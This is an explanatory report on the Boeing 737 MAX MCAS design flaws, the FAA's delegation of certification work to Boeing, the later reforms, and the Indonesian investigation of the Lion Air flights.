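Two more recommendations called on the FAA to develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots, then write them into its rules. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for estimating how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a particular design. The main guidance on system safety dated from 1988.

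In its last two recommendations, the NTSB called for standards for cockpit systems that tell pilots what to do first when many alerts go off at once, and for a requirement to install such systems. It cited the 2009 crash of an Air France Airbus A330 in the Atlantic, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify the underlying problem. The Airbus had a modern alerting system, so its crash is also a reason to doubt that a modern cockpit alone would have saved the MAX crews.

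### Why Boeing missed repeated activation

Boeing's engineers did discuss repeated MCAS activation. On 13 June 2016, less than three months after the redesign, a test pilot flying slowly found that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft. The authorized representative who had asked about the single sensor examined the flight data and recommended a closer look.

Over the next nine days, colleagues dismissed the concern. One engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was wrong, and another replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That was false for the kind of failure that later occurred. The second engineer may have been thinking of an electrical fault, which the aircraft's computers can detect, but a bent or badly calibrated sensor sends a normal signal with the wrong number.

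Another engineer asked whether the problem affected safety or only certification. A colleague wrote in an email that they did not think it was a safety issue, with one exception that accurately described the danger: a pilot could struggle against MCAS and gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

At a meeting on 22 June, the participants decided to raise the angle at which MCAS would activate, which they called an easy fix, and saw no need for further flight tests. They also considered a false high reading from a bad sensor, and concluded that other systems, such as the stick-shaker, would react to it too and that MCAS would be a small matter in comparison. They took these other alarms as a reason to worry less about MCAS, but the alarms were also a reason to expect the pilots to respond more slowly.

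In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had judged repeated MCAS activation to be no worse than a single activation. Boeing had recorded the reasoning in an email but not in the formal certification documents.

The judgement is correct if pilots reverse each command completely, because every new command then starts from the same position. But if a distracted pilot reverses only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, half a degree remains each time, and after five rounds the stabilizer is 2.5 degrees out of position before MCAS starts again. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that after two commands with no response from the pilot, the column became too heavy to move. Boeing had rated a single failure partly on the basis that a pilot could counter it with the elevator alone, which was no longer possible after two uncorrected commands.

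### Why the safety analysis fell behind the design

After the March 2016 redesign, Boeing had pilots assess MCAS again in a simulator and decided to keep the same hazard class. A reasonable argument for this was that moving the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at low speed has about the same effect as moving it less at high speed, so the larger limit did not necessarily make MCAS more powerful. But an aircraft with its nose down gains speed, which increases the effect of a stabilizer that is out of position.

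It is unclear how thoroughly Boeing tested the new version. Boeing told the NTSB that its simulator tests had included an unintended command of the maximum size. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators found that the lower hazard class had led Boeing not to test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated activation. Both accounts could be true if the tests Boeing described used the earlier limit.

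The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or its preliminary safety assessment to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds, which limited what FAA specialists could learn from those documents. Teal, who approved the redesign, told House committee staff that he had not known at the time that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

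Rating the failure as "major" also exempted Boeing from doing a failure modes and effects analysis. That analysis would have traced a false sensor reading through to the stabilizer, the stick-shaker and the airspeed display, and would probably have shown that the rating was too low.

Boeing had also set its own requirements for MCAS, including that it not interfere with recovery from a dive. Boeing's John Hamilton acknowledged to Congress in October 2019 that MCAS had put the aircraft into dives from which the crews could not recover.

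### The redesign approved in 2020

MCAS remains on the MAX because the aircraft still needs it to meet the handling rules. The FAA approved these main changes in November 2020:

- MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, MCAS and speed trim switch off for the rest of the flight and a warning light comes on.
- MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises above the threshold. Using the trim switches no longer resets it.
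- The total movement is limited, so that pilots can always keep the aircraft level with the column alone.
- Each of the two flight control computers checks the other's commands to the stabilizer and can block a wrong one.

The first change alone would have stopped MCAS on both accident flights, on which the sensors differed by about 20 and 59 degrees. A single activation can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, which supports the view that the size of each command was less of a problem than the false readings and the repeated activations.

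MCAS can still run on one sensor if the computers detect an electrical fault in the other and ignore its readings. A second, undetected failure on the same flight could then trigger MCAS, but only once. The FAA considers this combination extremely improbable.

Boeing also fixed a warning message that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree. The message was supposed to be standard, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. More than 80 per cent of the MAX fleet lacked a working message, according to the House committee staff. Boeing revised or added eight emergency checklists and rerouted wiring that was too close together to meet a 2007 rule.

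The FAA also changed the standard for pilots' reactions, requiring that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Boeing therefore no longer had to show that pilots would respond within four seconds. The other two assumptions, about recognition and distraction, also matter much less if the aircraft stays controllable while the crew works out what is wrong.

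This time the FAA delegated none of the decisions about whether the MCAS changes complied with its rules. Its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Boeing produced a single safety analysis covering MCAS and everything connected to it, and the simulator evaluations included airline pilots with different levels of experience. The review also found a rare computer fault, unrelated to the angle-of-attack sensors, that would have required a quick response from the pilots. The checks between the two computers address this fault. If Boeing and the FAA had analyzed the original system this way, they would very likely have found the sensor problem.

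### The 2024 rule on system safety

The FAA published a broader rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), on 27 August. It standardizes how manufacturers assess the safety of airliner systems, including flight controls and engines. The rule took effect on 26 September and does not appear to have changed since. NIST, the US standards agency, lists a new edition of the FAA's accompanying guidance, dated 30 August 2024.

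The rule mainly targets latent failures, according to AIN's *FAA Updates Certification Requirements for Safety Systems* (2024). These are faults that stay hidden until something else goes wrong, such as the failure of a backup that nobody notices until the crew needs it. Aviation Week's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns* (2024) reports that the rule addresses four older NTSB recommendations from three accident investigations.

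MCAS had a different problem, because its failure was not hidden: the false readings affected the aircraft immediately and set off alarms. More consistent assessments should help in general, but a manufacturer still has to decide how serious a failure is before it knows which requirements apply. It can rate a dangerous failure too low if it assumes that pilots will always respond correctly within seconds. The NTSB's recommendations on testing such assumptions address this more directly.

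## Certification work done by the manufacturer's own staff

Boeing judged how dangerous an MCAS failure would be. By the time the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing employees were also deciding on the FAA's behalf whether the aircraft's flight controls met the agency's rules. US law allows this practice, called delegation, in which people outside government do some of the agency's certification work. The FAA and its predecessors have long used it.

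The FAA delegated most of the certification work to Boeing, and after the crashes many critics said that Boeing had certified its own aircraft. The engineers who advised the FAA on whether to delegate the approval of MCAS did not know how much the system had changed, although some of the agency's test pilots did.

### From individual designees to company units

Private individuals were helping federal agencies examine and test aircraft as early as the 1920s, according to Elias, the Congressional Research Service analyst. In the 1940s the government began formally appointing designees, many of them engineers and inspectors who worked for manufacturers. Section 44702(d) of Title 49 of the U.S. Code now lets the FAA delegate the examinations, tests and inspections needed to issue a certificate. The agency can withdraw a delegation at any time and can change or reverse a delegate's decision.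 Anyone affected by the decision can ask the FAA to reconsider it.

In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, which an industry advisory committee had recommended seven years earlier. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual designees and dealt with them directly. Under ODA, it authorizes a company, which chooses employees to act as authorized representatives and manages them as a unit. Boeing has had an ODA since 2009. By March 2021, 13 manufacturers could do design certification work on their own products under ODA.

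An authorized representative can approve test plans, review the results and find that part of a design complies with a rule. The FAA still issues the type certificate, and it does not delegate decisions to waive a rule or write a new one. When representatives do this work, the FAA considers them legally distinct from their employer. But the employer still pays them, and many also have ordinary engineering jobs there. During the MAX programme, the head of Boeing's ODA was also the vice president for safety, security and compliance at its commercial aircraft division.

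The manufacturer writes certification plans, each describing how it will show that a system or part of the aircraft meets the rules. The FAA then decides which plans to handle itself and which to delegate. Its stated policy is to delegate routine, well-established tasks so that its specialists can concentrate on new technology and what matters most for safety. To follow that policy, the FAA has to know which parts of a design are new or dangerous, and it learns this mainly from the manufacturer.

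### Approving designs and clearing finished aircraft

News reports often use "self-certification" for two different powers. Boeing's representatives can find that a design meets the rules, and they can issue airworthiness certificates for aircraft leaving the factory.

| Power | What Boeing's staff decide | What the FAA did after the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding compliance | Whether part of a design meets a rule | Made the findings on the MCAS changes itself in 2020 |
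| Issuing airworthiness certificates | Whether a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly | Took over for the MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022, and returned the power in July 2026 |

The problem with MCAS was in its design, and the software on each new MAX matched what the FAA had approved. Taking away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates therefore could not have prevented the crashes. It addressed the separate risk of manufacturing defects.

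### How the FAA handed over the certification plans

In a 2020 report, the Transportation Department's inspector general counted how many of the MAX's certification plans the FAA had delegated at different times. The Seattle Times' account of the report, published in The Columbian, a Washington State newspaper, gives these figures.

| Date | Plans delegated to Boeing | Total plans | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
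| Late 2013 | 28 | 87 | 32% |
| Late 2016 | 79 | 91 | 87% |
| March 2017 | 91 | 91 | 100% |

The FAA at first kept about two thirds of the plans but eventually handed over all of them. By 2016, it had handed over the flight control and stabilizer plans, which covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

The FAA probably did more than the final figure suggests. The figure counts plans for which Boeing gave the final approval, and FAA specialists may already have spent years on some of them. FAA pilots also flew the aircraft, and the agency issued the certificate. The timing of one delegation request is more troubling. Boeing asked the FAA to delegate responsibility for the system that included MCAS, and the FAA engineer who had reviewed the system's safety assessment recommended agreeing. He later told the inspector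 general that he had not known MCAS had become more powerful.

A manufacturer can have good reasons to ask for more delegation late in a programme, since the FAA has by then seen much of the evidence and the remaining work may be routine. But Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in March 2016, in the same period that the FAA was delegating its remaining plans. A decision to delegate that was reasonable for the first version of MCAS needed review after the redesign, and the engineer had no reason to reconsider it.

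FAA managers may also have encouraged the handover. *Delegated to Boeing*, a press account reposted on a pilots' forum, describes interviews with several of the agency's technical experts, who said that managers had pressed them to speed up the process as certification went on. MAX development was then about nine months behind the Airbus A320neo. Because the experts were anonymous, their account is weaker evidence than the inspector general's counts, but it is consistent with those counts.

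### What Boeing told the FAA about MCAS

Boeing mentioned the MCAS software to the FAA at meetings in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the larger engines and other differences from earlier 737s, as Insurance Journal reported from the inspector general's timeline. The FAA did not review MCAS in detail because Boeing had assured it that the software would rarely activate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

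The FAA relies on manufacturers to point out which of their changes deserve its attention, according to an inspector general's finding reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). Boeing did not single out MCAS, and had decided in 2013 to present it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim.

Two Boeing documents would have given FAA engineers a reason to examine the MAX more closely. One was an analysis of how likely the plane's systems were to fail. In it, Boeing classed the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but acceptable because it was extremely unlikely. Boeing considered the analysis an internal document and did not submit it to the FAA. If this referred to the failure of a single sensor, the conclusion conflicted with the FAA's guidance on single failures.

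The other was the hazard assessment that Boeing revised in 2016 after making MCAS more powerful. It included the finding that a pilot reaction slower than ten seconds would be catastrophic, but Boeing did not give the assessment to the FAA to review.

Boeing may not have broken any requirement by keeping these documents from the FAA. The process required certain documents, and the company did not think these were among them. This is a good reason to change the list of required documents, but it does less to excuse Boeing. The company knew that the FAA was judging a system whose design had changed, and the FAA could not have known to ask for an analysis it had never heard of.

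### Who at the FAA knew about the change

Some FAA staff learned that MCAS had become more powerful, but the people who most needed that information did not receive it. Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its importance. FAA pilots test-flying the MAX in the summer of 2016 also knew about it.

| FAA staff | What they did for the MAX | What they knew about the redesigned MCAS |
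|---|---|---|
| Test pilots | Flew the aircraft before approval | Knew that it now also worked at low speeds |
| Certification engineers | Reviewed the safety assessment and advised on what to delegate | Key engineers did not know about the change |
| Training staff | Set the level of pilot training and agreed what to leave out of the manual | Key officials did not know about the change |

A test pilot could feel how MCAS changed the aircraft's handling, but when the system worked properly, the change would have seemed an improvement. The engineers were responsible for asking what would happen if it failed, but the safety assessment they had did not describe the redesign. The official who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual thought the system still had Boeing's original design.

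Any of these groups might have noticed the danger by combining what it knew with what the others knew, but nobody was responsible for making sure this happened. The inspector general blamed poor communication both between Boeing and the FAA and within the FAA. The poor communication within the FAA would have existed even if the agency had delegated nothing, because its pilots and engineers were all government employees.

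FAA engineers first examined MCAS in detail in January 2019, more than two months after the Lion Air crash and about 20 months after the MAX entered service. Several told the inspector general that they had never before seen a full account of how it worked. In a report on the original certification, the engineers concluded that Boeing's information was too unclear and incomplete for an independent reviewer of the safety assessment to fully understand MCAS or how its interactions with other systems might affect safety.

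FAA managers were still reviewing that report when the second aircraft crashed on 10 March. They never finished it, because they considered it "overtaken by events". Giving the engineers better information was not enough to make the agency act quickly, although the engineers were studying how the FAA had certified MCAS, not deciding whether the MAX should keep flying.

### The questions that stayed inside Boeing

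Boeing chose authorized representatives from its own staff to act for the FAA. One of them asked about the single sensor in 2015 and about repeated activation in June 2016. Boeing engineers also discussed false sensor readings in 2016, but they decided none of these issues was a serious safety problem, and nobody told the FAA about them.

The representative's questions almost exactly described what went wrong on the two accident flights. They are good evidence that authorized representatives can have the expertise that supporters of delegation say they have, since no FAA engineer appears to have raised the same points before the first crash. But a representative is supposed to use that expertise for the FAA, and this one apparently accepted answers from colleagues at the company that wanted the design approved.

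It would be unfair to put much of the blame on the representative, who asked twice and got answers from colleagues that sounded reasonable. An FAA specialist might have accepted the same answers. But the specialist would have had no schedule to meet, and could have asked to see the analysis behind the mistaken claim that MCAS would shut down if a sensor reading was wrong.

### Pressure on the representatives

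Several surveys and audits suggest that Boeing engineers working as the FAA's representatives found it hard to be independent. The inspector general described a survey from the middle of the MAX programme in which many of them said managers put them under "undue pressure". In Boeing's own 2016 survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

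Boeing conducted the survey itself before either crash, so neither hindsight nor hostility to the company can explain the result. The survey measured what people felt, but it does not show how often pressure changed a finding. The inspector general's second report, in 2021, comes closer to showing that, citing documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed representatives to approve something quickly "without sufficient time to perform a review".

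He concluded that Boeing's ODA was not adequately independent. He also recommended that the FAA examine whether engineers have a conflict of interest when they both settle the details of a design and judge on the agency's behalf whether it complies.

The House committee staff also obtained a draft of a survey of FAA safety staff, carried out after the crashes. In it, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry. The respondents see this work up close, but they answered when the MAX was constantly in the news, and they may prefer to keep work that the agency delegates. Labor unions had raised similar concerns in 2015, when they told Congress's audit office that the FAA lacked the resources to oversee an expanded ODA programme.

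### The case for delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft better than any regulator could. An engineer who has worked on a flight control system for years will notice things in a test result that a visiting official would miss. The representative's questions about MCAS support this argument.

They also argue that the FAA has too few people to do the work itself. In 2021 its certification service had about 1,350 employees and a budget of about $260 million to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers. Boeing's ODA unit alone had 1,500 people. Many did the FAA's work only part of the time, but replacing even a third of them with full-time officials would have enlarged the service by more than a third. The FAA would also have had to hire from a small pool of specialists, many of whom already worked for manufacturers and could earn more there.

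The FAA's shortage of staff is also an argument against delegating so much. The office that supervised Boeing's ODA had only 47 people, about one for every 32 in the unit, and 25 of them were engineers and technical project managers. These engineers had to do certification work as well as oversee Boeing's. According to the inspector general, they worked in a culture "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules". Delegation lets the FAA employ fewer officials, but it still needs enough of them to check the delegated work.

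The third argument is the safety record. Over five years, the world's airlines had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than ten years. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said the FAA's certification process had played a major role in this record, and delegation was part of that process throughout.

The safety record shows that flying can be very safe under delegation, but it is weaker evidence for the ODA system in particular. Airliners can stay in service for decades, so the FAA approved many of the designs behind these figures before Boeing got its ODA in 2009. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also contributed to the record, and a flaw in certification may not show up in the statistics until it lets a dangerous design through.

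The international panel asked whether ODA had become so bureaucratic that it stifled communication, but took no position on whether the programme was a good idea. Regulators who thought it had could recommend simplifying the process without taking any work away from Boeing. The panel's concern fits the evidence on MCAS fairly well. The people who understood the system and the people who should have questioned it did not talk to each other enough, and more paperwork would not necessarily have changed that.

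The FAA delegated certification work partly on instructions from Congress. In laws passed in 2012 and 2018, Congress told the agency to streamline certification and make fuller use of delegation, and also ordered reviews of how safely and efficiently the system worked.

### The charge of regulatory capture

The House committee staff were harsher, calling the FAA's poor oversight "the pernicious result of regulatory capture", meaning that the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to regulate. Their best evidence is cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own specialists and sided with Boeing. One case was about how well the MAX's rudder cables needed to be protected from debris if an engine broke apart, and another was about lightning protection on the 787.

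These disputes are better evidence of regulatory capture than anything the FAA did about MCAS while certifying the MAX. In both, the specialists understood the problem and objected, and managers overruled them. The managers were entitled to disagree and may have been right. But a pattern of decisions in the manufacturer's favor after it complained would suggest that the agency was not judging the evidence independently.

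Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee reached some similar conclusions in December 2020. They found that, during the work to return the MAX to service, Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. They also thought that senior FAA officials might have obstructed the inspector general's review of the crashes. Criticism of the FAA therefore came from committees led by both parties, Republicans in the Senate and Democrats in the House.

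The simulator finding is particularly serious because the tests took place after both crashes, when everyone involved knew how much depended on pilots' reactions. The allegation of obstruction is weaker, because the Senate staff wrote only that it "may have" happened.

The FAA's key engineers did not know that MCAS had changed, so regulatory capture does not explain very well how the agency missed the danger. A captured agency would have known about the problem and let it pass. The Department of Transportation OIG also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process was partly at fault, because it let the manufacturer decide what the regulator should worry about. Close relations with Boeing may have made FAA managers slower to see that as a problem.

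The Transportation Department's general counsel, Steven Bradbury, put more of the responsibility on the manufacturer. In a memo attached to the 2020 report, he wrote that certification "relies on receiving complete, candid information from manufacturers". He was defending his own department, but he was right about how the system worked. The FAA needs a way to find out when the information is incomplete, because a manufacturer that leaves something out, even by mistake, will not report the omission.

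### What the 2020 act changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act kept delegation but changed what manufacturers must disclose and what the FAA may delegate. A manufacturer seeking approval for an airliner must now give the FAA full details of any system that can operate the flight controls or change the aircraft's path without a pilot's command. The manufacturer must explain how the system can fail, submit a safety assessment, and report any failure it expects to be hazardous or catastrophic. It must also update the FAA when it learns something new.

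MCAS would have fallen under this rule. Boeing could not have treated the revised hazard assessment as an internal document, and describing MCAS as part of speed trim would not have exempted it, because speed trim also moves the stabilizer without a pilot's command. The rule still depends partly on the manufacturer's judgement, because the manufacturer has to report the failures that it considers hazardous or catastrophic, and Boeing rated an MCAS failure in normal flight as only major. But the manufacturer must describe automatic systems whatever the rating.

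The act also bars the FAA from delegating findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about human behavior behind them. Under that rule, the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would react to MCAS within four seconds before letting Boeing's representatives approve the system.

Other provisions deal with the representatives' independence. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new representative a manufacturer selects. It must also assign safety advisers who can talk to representatives directly. As Elias described, the act makes it illegal to interfere with representatives' duties by putting undue pressure on them or giving them unrelated work.

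The representative who asked about the single sensor could have taken the question to the FAA if they had had a direct contact there, though it is less certain that they would have. A law against pressuring representatives works only if people report the pressure, and more than a quarter of the respondents in Boeing's 2016 survey were afraid to report it.

The FAA has been slow to complete some of the related changes. It agreed to all 14 recommendations in the inspector general's 2021 report, but planned to take until the end of 2025 to complete some of them. The inspector general still lists two as open. One is to update the Changed Product Rule, and the other is to set firmer procedures for the group that evaluates pilot training, including formal records of what it approves. In 2016, that group had agreed by email to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the manual.

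### The 2024 expert panel

The act also required the FAA to appoint a panel of experts to review safety culture and delegation at manufacturers. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, a few weeks after the Alaska Airlines accident. It found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently. Boeing had reorganized its ODA to make interference harder, but managers could still retaliate against representatives, for example through their pay.

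The experts made 53 recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. The FAA accepted all of them in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The large share for Boeing suggests that the panel thought a company has to build independence into its management, since an FAA official will rarely be present when a supervisor decides on an employee's raise.

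In October 2024 the inspector general found further problems with the FAA's part of the work, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024). The FAA had not made Boeing provide enough detail about allegations of undue pressure, and changes to the FAA's review process had delayed decisions on them. FAA managers had begun a request to expand the work of Boeing's ODA without knowing that investigations into such allegations were still under way. The FAA also had no criteria for deciding when to return powers it had taken from Boeing. The agency accepted all 16 of the inspector general's recommendations.

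### Returning airworthiness certification to Boeing

The missing criteria mattered most for airworthiness certificates. Before the crashes, the FAA and Boeing had shared the job of issuing them for the MAX. In a letter of 26 November 2019, the FAA took over the job completely, as AIN (2019) reported. It said it would keep the power until Boeing had, at a minimum, "fully functional quality control and verification processes" and stable delivery procedures. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of manufacturing defects. (Some later reports date the FAA's decision to the Alaska Airlines accident of 2024, but the letter shows that it was earlier for the MAX.)

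Boeing kept its ODA throughout, so its representatives could still make findings about designs. In May 2025 the FAA renewed the authorization for three years. That September it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The change took effect three days later. The FAA said that over eight months its production quality findings were similar in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when FAA inspectors did (Claims Journal, 2026, *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*).

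Having Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors work in alternating weeks was a sensible test. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, they would probably have recorded fewer defects than the FAA's inspectors did on similar aircraft. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its staff had a strong reason to be careful. The test is better evidence that they can inspect properly than that they will keep doing so when the factory is under pressure to deliver. The FAA also does not appear to have said beforehand how close the two sets of results had to be.

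The FAA argues mainly that the change frees inspectors to look for defects earlier in production. This is reasonable because a final check can easily miss a mistake that later work has covered up. The benefit depends on the agency moving those inspectors to the factory floor, which it said it would do.

The decision gave Boeing no new power over designs. For design approvals, the limits in the 2020 act still apply.

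### The inspector general's new audit

In November 2026 the inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that he cited several reports of shortcomings and the Alaska Airlines accident. His office last audited the FAA's oversight of suppliers in 2008. In 2024 it found that FAA inspectors had not made sure suppliers carried out checks to confirm that they could make parts to the approved design.

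The auditors will also examine a recently revised FAA method for assessing risk in its oversight of manufacturers, as the German aviation site airliners.de reported in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*. In 2021 the inspector general criticized the agency for not yet basing its oversight of ODAs on risk. But the new audit covers production, not how Boeing's representatives approve designs, and it has produced no findings yet.

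## What the accident investigators found

Boeing assumed that any crew would deal with an MCAS failure within seconds. The Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations documented how three crews responded to one. Two of the flights crashed. The third, the Lion Air aircraft's last flight before its crash, landed safely with the same fault.

### A broken sensor and its replacement

The Lion Air aircraft had been in service for about ten weeks when the speed and altitude readings disappeared from the captain's display on a flight from Tianjin in China to Manado in Indonesia. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) traces the fault to wiring inside the left angle-of-attack sensor that made contact only when warm. The aircraft's computers detected that the signal was invalid, so the pilots saw warning flags instead of wrong numbers.

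Engineers reset and tested the equipment, but the fault kept coming back. On 28 October 2018 an engineer at Denpasar, on Bali, replaced the sensor with a second-hand one that Xtra Aerospace, a Florida repair company, had overhauled a year earlier. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, and this time the computers accepted the signal as valid.

Investigators worked out how Xtra could have made this mistake without noticing. Its technicians used an angle meter with a "relative" setting, which measures from an arbitrary starting point. If someone left the meter on that setting, both of the sensor's internal measuring devices could be wrong by the same amount. At Xtra's workshop, investigators gave a sensor a 25-degree error this way, and the standard tests did not detect it. The sensor manufacturer's manual did not list this meter, but the FAA's local office had accepted it as equivalent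 to the recommended one.

A test at Denpasar should have caught the error. The engineer did not have the recommended equipment and used an approved alternative, moving the vane to three positions and reading the angle at each. The engineer said the sensor had passed but had not recorded the readings, and the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft. When the NTSB and Boeing tried the same method on a sensor with a 33-degree error, they could easily see the error. KNKT could not establish that the engineer had done the test properly.

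### The flight that landed

Flight 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta at about 21:20 Jakarta time that evening, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat. The captain's stick-shaker started at takeoff and continued for 96 minutes, until landing. The captain kept takeoff thrust and held the nose at 15 degrees. He knew about the new sensor, and he compared his display with the standby instruments and worked out that his own was wrong. He handed control to the first officer, whose display was reliable.

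Once the flaps were up, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The off-duty pilot warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the control column was too heavy to hold. After three of these movements the captain concluded that the stabilizer was running away, and at 21:28 he used the cutout switches to turn off its electric trim motor. A few minutes later he turned the motor back on, but the nose-down movement returned almost at once, so he switched it off again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

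The crew had found a remedy without knowing the cause. None of their three checklists included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, so they flew on to Jakarta. KNKT called this decision highly unusual. Boeing had records of 30 flights with stick-shaker warnings since 2001, and only five, including this one, had continued to their destinations.

In the maintenance log, the captain reported disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a warning light related to the feel of the controls. He did not mention the runaway stabilizer, the cutout switches, or the stick-shaker, which he thought was a consequence of the other faults. An engineer in Jakarta followed the instructions for the faults in the log, flushed the air-pressure lines and cleaned a connector. Those instructions did not include checking the angle-of-attack readings. The instructions for an "AOA disagree" message did,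 but Boeing's software error prevented this aircraft from displaying that message.

The captain also filed an electronic safety report saying that the speed trim system was running "to the wrong direction". Lion Air's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

### Lion Air 610

The next crew took off at 06:20 on 29 October. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the previous flight's problems. The captain, who was flying, had flu. The airline had called in the first officer at four in the morning for a flight that was not on his schedule.

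The stick-shaker started at once. The first officer asked the captain whether he wanted to return to the airport but got no answer. The captain asked him to carry out the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed, but he did not, and he took more than three and a half minutes to find the checklist. The checklist probably would not have helped much, because it required pilots to compare their airspeeds with the aircraft steady and in trim, which MCAS made impossible. It also required them to distrust a reading more than 20 knots from the expected value, and the two pilots' readings were only about 15 knots apart.

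When the crew first retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain trimmed it back up and called for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them disabled MCAS, but he had no way of knowing that. Nearly three minutes later the flaps came up again, and the recording contains no discussion of it.

MCAS then activated 21 times in just over five minutes, and the captain trimmed the nose back up each time. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the checklist and answering air traffic controllers, who gave the flight eight heading instructions after he reported a flight control problem. Neither pilot declared an emergency, which would have given the flight priority.

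At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much he had been trimming. He had mostly kept the stabilizer above 5 units on the cockpit's trim scale, where zero is fully nose-down. KNKT's timeline shows that it quickly fell below that level after the handover.

| MCAS activation | Nose-down trim by MCAS | Nose-up trim by first officer | Trim setting after MCAS |
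|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 |
| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 |

The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but he trimmed the nose up for only 10 seconds, while MCAS trimmed it down for 23. Neither pilot had used the cutout switches when the flight data recorder stopped at 06:31:54.

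### The Indonesian report's nine factors

KNKT named nine contributing factors and did not rank them. They are easier to weigh when sorted into three groups by the part each played. A triggering fault starts the trouble. A design weakness lets that one fault endanger the aircraft. A defence, such as an inspection, an alert or a pilot's response, should detect the fault or limit the harm.

| Contributing factor | Part it played |
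|---|---|
| Boeing's assumptions about how crews would respond were wrong | Design weakness |
| On those assumptions, and without a full review of the alerts, Boeing judged one sensor acceptable | Design weakness |
| MCAS relied on one sensor | Design weakness |
| Manuals and training did not cover MCAS | Failed defence |
| The "AOA disagree" message did not work | Failed defence |
| A repair left the replacement sensor misaligned | Triggering fault |
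| Nobody detected the misalignment at installation | Failed defence |
| The log omitted the stick-shaker and the runaway stabilizer procedure | Failed defence |
| The crew could not manage the alerts, the MCAS activations and the radio calls together | Failed defence |

The number of factors of each kind is a poor guide to their importance. More than half of the nine factors are failed defences, which can make the report look like a story of many people doing their jobs badly, but Boeing was also responsible for two of these, the missing manual pages and the broken message.

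### What the FAA did between the crashes

The FAA carried out a preliminary risk assessment on 5 November 2018 and decided it had to act urgently. Two days later it issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals. The directive warned that one false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and possibly a crash. It listed the likely signs, including a stick-shaker on one side only, and told pilots to use the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the stabilizer trim switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. A note added that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before moving the switches to cutout.

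The directive did not mention MCAS. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines on 10 November, and the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots, told its members that this was the first description of it they had seen. Pilots could follow the directive without knowing the name, but a crew that knew about MCAS would have known that it worked only with the flaps up and would start again after each use of the trim switches.

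In early December, FAA engineers estimated that without a correction to MCAS, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the whole fleet, according to staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose investigation made the analysis public a year later. The engineers assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft and that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly to the failure. The FAA treated the directive as an interim measure until Boeing could change the software.

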